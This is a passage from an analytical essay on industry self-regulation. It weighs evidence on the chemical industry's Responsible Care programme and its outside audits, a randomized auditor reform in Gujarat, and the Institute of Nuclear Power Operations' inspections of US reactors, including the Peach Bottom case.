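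One comparison in the earlier version favours Responsible Care. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at member plants and by 2.6% a year at non-member plants. But a few extremely dirty plants dominate these averages, and the standard deviation across the whole sample was about ten times the mean. If a handful of the worst members cleaned up, the members' average would drop sharply even if the typical member did no better than the typical non-member.

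Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found some support for this reading. Plants that had been dirtier responded better to membership, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members or faced more pressure from them. Cleaner plants tended to get worse. But the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee in only about 1% of the yearly records from member plants.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did not design their study to explain why membership might increase pollution, but they suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cutting emissions. They also concede that their comparison would understate the programme's benefit if non-members improved in response to it. All their data come from before the association made outside audits compulsory in 2005.

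### Did members have fewer accidents?

American companies adopted Responsible Care in response to a fatal gas leak, so accidents may be a better test of the programme than pollution. Plant managers could have concentrated on the process safety code and less on the pollution code. The same two economists therefore compiled accident records for 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which employers had to report to the federal workplace safety agency.

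The table shows the results in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* for accidents per 100 plants a year. Code-related accidents are those involving leaks, fires, explosions or similar process failures, or violations of safety law on matters the codes cover.

| Type of accident | Actual rate, members | Actual rate, non-members | Modelled rate for members without the programme | Estimated effect of the programme |
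|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.59 | 1.12 | 4.31 | 2.99 fewer |
| Code-related accidents | 1.19 | 0.74 | 6.70 | 5.75 fewer |
| Fatal accidents | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.60 fewer (not significant) |

Member plants had more accidents than non-member plants, but they were also much bigger, with an average of 264 employees against 102 in the earlier version of the pollution study. Adjusting for workforce size reverses the comparison, giving a rough rate of 0.6 accidents a year per 10,000 workers at member plants and 1.1 at the others. This does not show that members were safer, because the accident and employment figures come from different samples and accidents may not rise in proportion to the workforce.

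To estimate how membership affected accident rates, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used regulatory pressure over pollution as an outside influence on whether companies joined. They measured this pressure by the share of a company's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. Federal law was going to force companies to cut these pollutants anyway, so a company with a high share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and benefit from the publicity. The equipment used to cut these pollutants burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant. It has little to do with guard rails or pressure build-up in a reactor, so the economists thought it would not affect accidents directly.

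On this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. That would be a large effect for a code without penalties, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. It also implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members actually had. This is possible if the most dangerous companies were especially keen to join, but 304 accidents are limited evidence for such a large difference.

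The second row of the table raises a more basic problem. Code-related accidents are a subset of all serious accidents, yet their estimated rate without the programme is 6.70, above the 4.31 for all serious accidents. These figures can't both be right, and the mismatch suggests that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The economists estimated each category separately, so nothing in the method forced the results to agree.

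In the accident study, companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join Responsible Care. *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) used a similar measure, taken from the previous year, and found that such companies were less likely to be members. It covered a later period and included different controls, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But if the relationship can change direction, the explanation for why these companies joined seems less certain.

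When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they found that members had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so the estimate implies a reduction of about 30% from the 2.25 expected without the program. Matching would understate the benefit if companies with hidden dangers were more likely to join, but a modest reduction still seems more believable than one of 69%.

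### Did preventing accidents pay for itself?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to companies' different incentives to prevent each. An accident destroys equipment and raises insurance and legal bills, so preventing it saves money. Many of the toxic releases in the federal register were legal, and a company that cut them might gain nothing. Managers can also make a plant safer partly by being more attentive, and workers have strong reason to cooperate, whereas cutting pollution often requires a redesigned process or expensive treatment equipment.

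If safety is profitable, though, it is not obvious why companies needed a pledge. The economists answer that senior managers overlook worthwhile precautions until something draws their attention to them. Responsible Care drew their attention by requiring a signature from the chief executive, safety audits by the plant's own staff and regular meetings with peers.

The study's figures allow a rough check on the profit from membership. The study puts the average property damage from an accident at $26 million. If membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants, the average plant would save about $780,000 a year, which would probably cover a good deal of management time. At 0.66 accidents, the saving would be about $170,000. It is much less clear that this would cover the cost of carrying out more than 100 management practices, for which the study gives no figure. The damage estimate may also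 be too high, since an accident can send three workers to hospital without wrecking much equipment, but it leaves out injuries, lawsuits and lost production.

Share prices are separate evidence that accidents were expensive. Barnett and King found that a company's shares lost about 1% of their expected value in the five days after an accident at one of its plants injured or killed someone. The loss was much larger if an employee died.

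Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Safety can require spending as well as attention. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran themselves cite the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which federal investigators blamed on cost-cutting and a failure to invest. Gunningham notes that companies often save substantial sums through recycling and energy efficiency, so pollution control does not always lose money.

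The contrast also has other possible causes. Bhopal was an accident, so managers may have cared more about preventing another one. Accidents are also harder to hide than routine emissions, and they hurt rival companies, which gave those rivals a reason to press for safety. A proper test would compare plants where accidents cost the company a lot with plants where they cost it little, to see whether the programme worked better where accidents cost more. The study does not include this comparison, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

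### What the programme did for share prices

Responsible Care seems to have succeeded more clearly at protecting the industry's reputation than at making plants cleaner or safer. After Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical company reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 1.1%. Barnett and King found that this loss became negligible once the programme began.

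Barnett and King measured how share prices reacted to accidents by predicting each company's returns from the movement of the whole market, then adding up the differences between actual and predicted returns over the five days after an accident. Their data cover 735 companies from 1980 to 2000. They also checked whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal as the years passed, and found no significant effect of time.

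The improvement was in how other companies' shares reacted to accidents at member companies. Before the programme, an accident at a company in the trade association hurt those shares by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at an outsider. Afterwards it hurt them by about 0.3 points less. Members' shares were no better protected than non-members' from accidents at other companies. Companies in the programme were therefore paying for a benefit that the whole industry enjoyed, so one would expect free riding.

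Barnett and King suspect that communication made the difference, because earlier work had not found that members performed better environmentally. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency information service. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, although he still expected accidents. But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated. If members really were having fewer accidents, investors may also have had good reason to treat each one as less of a warning.

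The industry received much of the reward it wanted while its members were cutting pollution no faster than other companies, which is a problem for anyone using a pledge to predict conduct.

### The association's current figures

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme and publishes results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists these changes among members since 2017:

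- Energy intensity fell by 5%.
- Greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14%.
- Sulphur oxide intensity fell by 39%, and nitrogen oxide intensity by 15%.
- Hazardous air pollutants fell by 6%.

Most of these figures are intensities, or amounts relative to output or another measure of activity. If production grew by 20% while greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14%, total emissions would rise by about 3%. The figure for hazardous air pollutants appears to be a total, but a 6% fall over about eight years is slow, and the fact sheet does not show whether the most toxic substances fell or the milder ones. It also gives no figures for non-members, so the same improvements could have occurred across the industry even if Responsible Care had no effect.

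The American Chemistry Council reports that its members' rate of worker safety incidents is almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall and nearly five times better than that of US manufacturing. But members differ from other companies in size and products, as they did in the 1990s, and companies that were already safer may have joined or stayed. A worker safety rate can also improve because fewer people fall or cut themselves, with no change in the risk of a large gas leak. To judge that risk, an outsider would need counts of leaks, fires and explosions at member plants and at similar plants outside the programme.

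## Do outside audits make a code work?

Compulsory outside audits made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents at Responsible Care plants. But in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, plants cut pollution after they were barred from choosing and paying their own auditors. The two schemes also differed in what the auditors measured and who received their reports.

### What the chemical auditors checked

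The chemical manufacturers' association first tried a milder check, letting members from 1996 have people from other companies review how they ran the programme. More than 60% did so. These reviews did not make members much more open with the public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) recount in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that when a campaign group asked member plants in 1998 for information the programme required them to share, only 25% were willing and able to provide it.

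In 2002 the association's board decided to require third-party certification. Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the association, explained why in *Quality Digest* magazine in 2006. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders who gave the programme little credit were calling for independent oversight. The law had also caught up, so that only 25% of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond legal ones by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988. Members argued fiercely over the change. Some feared that it would replace ethics with paperwork, and some pointed out that nobody had clearly shown that certified management systems improved performance.

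Members had to complete their first audits between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They came from firms approved by the association, which had approved more than a dozen by 2006. A company could choose either the association's own standard or one that added 27 requirements to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard of the International Organization for Standardization.

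Both standards describe a management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to set goals, train people, check results and correct mistakes. An auditor would look, for example, for a procedure for investigating incidents or for evidence of commitment from senior managers. Companies were supposed to show progress, but neither standard set a limit on emissions or accidents. In principle, a plant could release 100 tonnes of a toxic solvent every year and still pass if it tracked its releases and had a target and a plan for reducing them. Members reported their performance figures separately to the association, which posted them on its website.

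The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* introduces the audits with the words "Don't just take our word for it". According to the overview, the audits confirm that companies have implemented the programme's requirements, which is a narrower claim than saying their plants are clean or safe.

### Did certification change anything?

Vidovic and colleagues studied 821 plants and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The result held under several statistical models.

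In a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, which used a somewhat larger sample of 935 plants, the audits' apparent success depended on how emissions were compared. Average air emissions at member plants fell 37% after certification, from about 190,000 pounds a year to 120,000. At non-member plants they fell 18%, from 98,000 to 80,000. Because the biggest polluters dominate these averages, the economists repeated the comparison with logarithms, which give a 10% cut the same weight at a small plant as at a huge one. On that measure, emissions fell by about 46% at member plants and 50% at the others, so members no longer had an advantage.

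The draft doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Its main percentage estimate, adjusted for other differences, is compatible with anything from a 12% cut to a 25% increase. It also contains hints that members began to do better in 2009 and 2010, as one would expect if a management system takes years to affect a plant. But those were years of recession and weak recovery, which may have affected members and non-members differently. The economists also counted every plant of a certified company as certified, although auditors visited only a sample, so some of those plants may never have been audited.

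The evidence on accidents is weaker. Li and colleagues studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect of certification. In a supplement, they also reported no significant average effect on injuries or hospital admissions. But serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a real improvement. The 2014 draft covers 1,460 plants over 16 years and contains only 150 accidents. About 0.81% of member plants had an accident in a given year. The draft's estimate is compatible with a fall of 0.44 percentage points, so certification could have halved the accident rate without the study detecting it.

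The economists also had to guess at part of the membership list. Although the association had introduced audits partly to win public confidence, it refused to supply the list, despite repeated calls and emails. The economists therefore assumed that companies that were members in both 2001 and 2005 had been members in between.

Li and colleagues suggest that the audits added little because companies already had their own reasons to prevent accidents. When they repeated the earlier analysis of Responsible Care membership using data from 1995 onwards, they no longer found a significant reduction in accidents. The programme's early safety benefit may have faded, or other companies may have caught up.

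### The case for ISO 14001

Studies of ISO 14001, the standard on which the association modelled its certification, are more favourable to audits. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined nearly 3,700 American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that certified plants obeyed the law better than they would have without certification. In a companion study, they found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Michael Toffel found the same effect on emissions in a 2006 working paper, using a different method.

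King, Lenox and Terlaak disagreed in a 2005 study. According to Vidovic and colleagues' summary of it, outsiders could take certification as a sign that a company was working on its management system, but certification was not associated with lower emissions. If anything, certified plants improved slightly less than uncertified ones.

One likely reason for the conflict is that plants choose whether to seek an ISO 14001 certificate. According to *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020), the vast majority of plants that adopt an environmental management system never have it certified. Those that pay for an audit may already be set on cutting pollution. Potoski and Prakash tried to allow for this but may not have fully succeeded. Toffel found that the earliest plants to certify did best, which could mean that unusually keen companies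 went first, or that certification itself helped and had the most effect on keen companies.

Responsible Care is a better test in this respect because the association imposed audits on companies that had joined years earlier. But the economists left out plants that moved in or out of the programme, and some of their owners may have quit to avoid the audits.

Different people may also have cared about the two certificates. Phillips writes that some chemical companies needed ISO 14001 because their customers required it, so losing the certificate could have reduced their sales. If that pressure explains the better results, customers deserve part of the credit. The ISO 14001 studies make it plausible that audits can help, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Responsible Care studies.

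### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's work has a reason to give it a good report this year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor. They list ISO 14001 as one example. They also cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings widened when the first agency had more business at stake.

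Researchers were able to measure the problem and try a remedy in Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in air and water, and sends a report to the plant and to the state pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

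The plants still picked and paid the auditors, however. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers ran an experiment on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

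- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

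The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old system, to see how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the change.

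Plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly through cleaner waste water. Part of this difference comes from several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

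The package of reforms worked, but the experiment can't show which parts were necessary. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Random assignment alone might have failed, because an auditor who was paid too little would still have been tempted to skip the sampling. The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, a research organisation that supported the study. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not show whether the engineers doing the re-checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

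### What must an audit measure, and for whom?

Paying Responsible Care's auditors from a central fund would probably not have achieved much by itself. They checked whether a company had a management system, and an honest auditor could truthfully report that a heavily polluting company had one. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure pollution against a legal limit, so an honest report could show that a plant exceeded it. A second engineer could also repeat the measurement and catch a false reading. It is much harder to re-check a judgement that senior managers are committed to safety.

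Audit findings also have to reach someone who will act on them. In Gujarat the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it had disconnected about one in ten of the plants in the study at least once in the previous year. But it saved its harshest measures mostly for the worst offenders. It threatened closure or ordered a disconnection in over 70% of cases where a pollution reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

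All the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Plants slightly over the limit carried on much as before, even though their auditors were now more likely to report them. More truthful audits changed conduct only where an accurate report was likely to bring a heavy penalty. Responsible Care had no comparable penalty. An industry code could create one without a government, for instance if customers refused to buy from a company that failed its audit, but those customers would need to see the result and care about it.

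Auditors also can't judge a plant's safety by counting accidents, because serious ones are rare. At the accident rate in the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, the average plant would have a serious accident about once every 145 years. An auditor who visits every three years and finds a clean record has learned almost nothing about the danger. To judge it, the auditor would have to look for problems that tend to precede accidents, such as corroded pipes, disabled alarms, small leaks, and operators who don't know what to do when a gauge reads too high. That takes someone who understands the plant nearly as well as the people running it. America's nuclear utilities found such people among their own engineers and sent them to inspect one another's reactors.

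## Why did nuclear utilities submit to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations?

On 28 March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year, America's nuclear utilities had founded INPO to inspect all their plants. They submitted to it because they feared that one more accident would destroy the industry, and because insurers and the federal regulator could hurt a company that ignored its advice. Embarrassment in front of other chief executives also helped, but it failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, the plant admirers often cite as proof of INPO's power.

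### Why the industry wanted an inspector

James Ellis, a retired admiral who later ran INPO, blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error, equipment failure and poor design. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, he told a federal commission in 2010 that the accident had also exposed weak training and a failure to share experience between plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that President Jimmy Carter's panel on the accident had recommended forming a body like INPO. But no law required the utilities to form one.

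Nuclear utilities submitted because they had a great deal to lose. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a set of slides by Ellis (2015), reports that utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and that 97 were cancelled, at a cost of billions of dollars. Three Mile Island was only one reason for the cancellations, but another accident could have closed the reactors already running.

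In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, Taylor and Wolak (2012) point out that a government can give up nuclear power because the country can generate electricity in other ways. Banks are harder to do without, and Taylor and Wolak think this is why banks have had less reason than nuclear utilities to police one another.

Utilities also had less to lose by submitting than most other companies would have. Ellis notes that they served separate regions and so competed little. They used essentially the same technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so a visiting engineer from another utility could learn little that would hurt the host. He also credits a strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. Ellis subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", though other industries, including oil exploration and medicine,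 have looked into copying INPO.

INPO's founders first wanted directors from outside the industry, to keep INPO independent. Others argued successfully that utilities would not accept the authority of such a board. The directors have instead been chief executives of the companies that INPO inspects. In most industries this would look like an obvious conflict of interest, but each of these executives also stood to lose if another company ran its plant badly.

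### How INPO grades a plant

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, and sooner if it has concerns. By 2010 it had carried out more than 1,200 evaluations. Each team includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities, who take home any good ideas they see. The team works from written standards that the members helped develop, so a plant knows beforehand what the inspectors will look for, which Ellis's slides liken to an "open book quiz".

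INPO's inspectors watch people work as well as read their procedures. They assess the staff's knowledge, the condition of the equipment, the quality of the plant's programmes and the effectiveness of its managers. Their field notes from Peach Bottom in December 1985 give a standard, a finding and a recommendation for each topic. On management, for instance, they found that supervisors did too little daily monitoring and coaching, noted a related finding from 1984, and recommended that managers observe the work more often. On a later visit, INPO found that 22 of the 23 drawings it checked in one control room were out of date, by as many as 15 revisions. This check went further than Responsible Care's audits, in which a company could pass for having a system to control its documents.

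At the end, INPO briefs the company's chief executive in person, in front of the managers responsible for the plant. It also grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Plants with poor grades get follow-up visits to check on their progress.

INPO announces its grades once a year, at a closed meeting of all the utilities' chief executives. One of them described the meeting to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO and whom Taylor and Wolak quote at length. INPO's president first showed the names of the top-rated utilities and praised them, then worked down to those graded four and five and discussed their problems frankly in front of their peers. "It kind of hits you right between the eyeballs," the executive said. He called the method "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because chief executives are egotistical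 and all want the top grade of one.

INPO originally sent every evaluation report to the whole industry, to embarrass companies more widely. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them tactful. Utility chiefs worried about putting blunt criticism in writing, and INPO's staff were "pulling their punches". INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Ellis thinks this confidentiality made discussion of problems more candid. The closed meeting still embarrassed companies to some extent, but only in front of people who already had reasons to keep the industry's troubles private.

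### What a bad grade could cost

Utilities also had a financial reason to submit to INPO. They insure their plants through a collective company, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. In 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required, as a condition of Philadelphia Electric's coverage, that INPO send it every evaluation of the utility's reactors. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and despises the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

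Utilities also have to pay for one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, limits how much the industry must pay the public after a nuclear accident and sets out who pays:

- The site where the accident happened must carry $500 million of liability insurance.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all reactors of at least 100 megawatts share the excess equally, reactor by reactor, however safe their own plants are.
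- Each reactor's share cannot exceed $158,026,000, payable at no more than $24,714,000 a year, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023).

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counted 95 reactors in the insurance pool. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers of coverage would provide about $16.3 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion, before any surcharge, for an accident at another company's plant.

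Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why utilities founded INPO, but it probably explains less than he believes. The charge was much smaller in 1979, and no American accident has yet exhausted the first layer of insurance. Payments after Three Mile Island came to about $71 million. Most owners would have lost far more by losing the right to run their reactors than by paying their share for another owner's accident. The cap on liability also weakens the incentive, because it spares the industry the full cost of a catastrophe. The Congressional Research Service reports that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be capped at $47.8 billion.

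The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close, while INPO can only ask. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with a safety problem. Taylor and Wolak add that it has also pressed owners to change their management. A chief executive thinking of refusing INPO had to consider what the NRC might do next.

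### What happened at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, were among INPO's worst cases. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described their history in a confidential letter to Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988. The letter became available to outsiders after Austin (1988), then the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

| INPO's evaluation | Result | What the company did next |
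|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | "Clear evidence of declining performance" | Drew up an improvement plan in 1985 |
| December 1985 | Grade 5, the lowest | Drew up a more comprehensive plan after the NRC also complained |
| October 1986 | Grade 4 | Reorganised its nuclear management |
| September 1987 | Grade 5 again | Announced another reorganisation |

In January 1986 Pate told the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". According to a chronology compiled by the activist group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's inspectors had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. In April 1986, after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods, Pate flew to Philadelphia to meet privately with the company's two top executives.

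The company responded mostly with plans and new organisation charts. In late 1986 it also hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The operators resented the engineers. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. The NRC ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987.

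The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that on at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running a nuclear plant were asleep at the same time. Other operators played video games or held rubber-band fights in the control room.

INPO had identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but it had not caught the sleeping, and it raised the plant's grade five months before the NRC's order. Pate's letter places the misconduct in the "months preceding" the shutdown, so it may have become worse after INPO's visit. But a scheduled visit by experts is a poor way to find out what a night shift does when nobody is watching. The NRC had done no better. In 1985, one of its inspectors saw a Peach Bottom operator dozing at the controls, and the agency charged no violation, according to Three Mile Island Alert.

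Even with the plant closed, senior managers resisted INPO for months. In September 1987 they told the NRC that the trouble was mainly at the plant, not at headquarters, although INPO had told them the opposite. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was bringing him all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal interviews about the sleeping, which included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. It gave way only after Pate insisted.

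In January, Pate took his complaint beyond the company's executives. In a letter, he called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed it on headquarters, where nobody appeared to have been held to account. He had copies made for every director and asked the company to pass the letter to its insurer, the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and the NRC's most senior officials.

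Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later. The chairman, who was also the chief executive, retired in April, and in July the co-owners sued. The NRC let the plant prepare to restart in April 1989, by which time the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine.

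Taylor and Wolak, relying on Rees, present Peach Bottom as a case of INPO enforcing its recommendations against a stubborn owner. They credit an industry panel that INPO formed and leave out the NRC's shutdown order. By Pate's own chronology, the company's chief executive asked for the panel in April 1987, after the order. For two years, private warnings had produced only plans. The executives left only after the shutdown was costing the company millions of dollars a month and a letter to the directors, the insurer and the regulator had identified who was to blame.

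INPO's part still mattered. The NRC could close the plant, but Pate's letter gave the board a detailed case against its own management and was probably why the executives finally lost their jobs. Peach Bottom can't show how often peer pressure works, because outsiders would probably never have learned of a chief executive who was shamed by a private warning into fixing a plant. But it is good evidence that embarrassment alone can fail where it matters most, with managers who do not believe they have a problem. William Reilly, who co-chaired the federal commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, wanted oil drillers to have a body like INPO but "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

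### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors began to run better. Ellis told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor's capacity factor, its annual output as a share of the maximum possible, rose from about 63% in the 1980s to about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns, which safety systems trigger when something goes wrong, fell from about seven per reactor each year to none at the average plant. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

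Taylor and Wolak also cite a 1996 study by Paul David and two colleagues, who analysed how long each reactor ran before an unplanned outage. The risk of an outage had been falling at every plant since it opened, and it fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved the most. This is consistent with INPO concentrating on the worst performers, though some of the improvement may be chance.

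*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is the most direct evidence in INPO's favour, but a model can't make up for the lack of non-member utilities to compare with members. Comparing the years before and after 1979 doesn't help much either, because the accident that led to INPO's creation also led the NRC to change how it regulated.

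Several other changes also pushed utilities to run their reactors better:

- **Experience.** Studies have found that operators learn by doing, and American companies learned slowly at first because they used many different designs.
- **Consolidation.** The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and large operators applied the same procedures everywhere.
- **Pricing rules.** From 1988 California paid the owner of its Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price for each unit of electricity, well above the cost of producing it. Other states adopted similar schemes.
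- **Wholesale markets.** Many owners began selling power at market prices, and so earned more whenever a reactor kept running.

Raising a 1,000-megawatt reactor from 63% to 91% of its maximum output yields about 2.45 million extra megawatt-hours a year. Taylor and Wolak give a price of $50 to $60 a megawatt-hour and a running cost of $15, so the extra output is worth roughly $86 million to $110 million a year after running costs. Utilities therefore had a financial reason to raise output even without INPO's rankings, although they may have needed INPO to learn how.

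The timing helps somewhat to separate these causes. Events the industry classed as significant fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997. Most of that decline came before the large mergers of 2000 and 2001 and before most of the wholesale markets opened, so neither can explain much of it. INPO, tougher regulation and accumulated experience could each have contributed. The capacity factor is weaker evidence for INPO's effect. The typical reactor was still at 63% in the 1980s, when INPO had already been inspecting for years, and much of the later rise coincided with the changes in pricing and ownership.

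Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. An owner who keeps running a reactor that should be shut down will report a higher capacity factor, at least until something breaks. Taylor and Wolak worry about this in wholesale markets, where prices can reach $3,000 a megawatt-hour when power is scarce. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million in an hour, giving its owner a strong incentive to put off a repair.

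INPO probably made American reactors safer, because its inspectors looked for the right things and companies had several reasons to listen, but we don't know how much safer. Researchers could learn more by comparing plants that received bad grades with similar plants that narrowly avoided them, but INPO keeps the grades confidential.

### What the inspectors missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and INPO visits each plant about every two years, so its inspectors had probably been there while the hole was growing. The NRC's inspectors missed it too. Corrosion of this kind doesn't stop a reactor from running, so a good record on output and automatic shutdowns would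 have given little warning. The corrosion did not cause an accident, but it seriously qualifies the claim that the industry has had none since 1979.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group that has long criticised nuclear safety, raised a similar concern when the industry proposed replacing some of the NRC's engineering inspections with its own self-assessments. It argued that plants often fail to detect hidden faults that come to light later, sometimes when something goes wrong. The criticism was aimed at plants assessing themselves, and an outside INPO team has less reason to overlook a fault. But the team's members share the industry's training and habits, and may miss the same faults.

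Secrecy makes such failures harder for the public to discover. Pennsylvania's governor spent months asking Philadelphia Electric for information about Peach Bottom, and in September 1988 the state ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the two sides did not agree on access until February 1989, almost two years after the shutdown. Rees's account suggests that INPO would resist a more open system because its reports were blander when more people could read them. It may be impossible to have both candid inspectors and a well-informed public. But confidentiality is easier to defend when a public agency makes its own inspections, because people living near the plant can at least read the agency's reports.

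### The reactor startups

INPO is now trying to recruit companies that were not part of the industry in 1979. In April 2026, only Natura Resources, of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Camacho asked all nine about their plans. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but would not commit to it, and the other four did not reply or gave no answer. An adviser to Aalo said it was "too early" to adopt INPO's framework before the NRC had decided how it would oversee very small commercial reactors.

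The figure may overstate the refusal. The supplier programme had 11 members, including several other young companies, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. A company that has not built its reactor also has no operators for INPO to watch. That excuse is weakening, though, because five reactor designs went critical, meaning they sustained a nuclear chain reaction, between June and early November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

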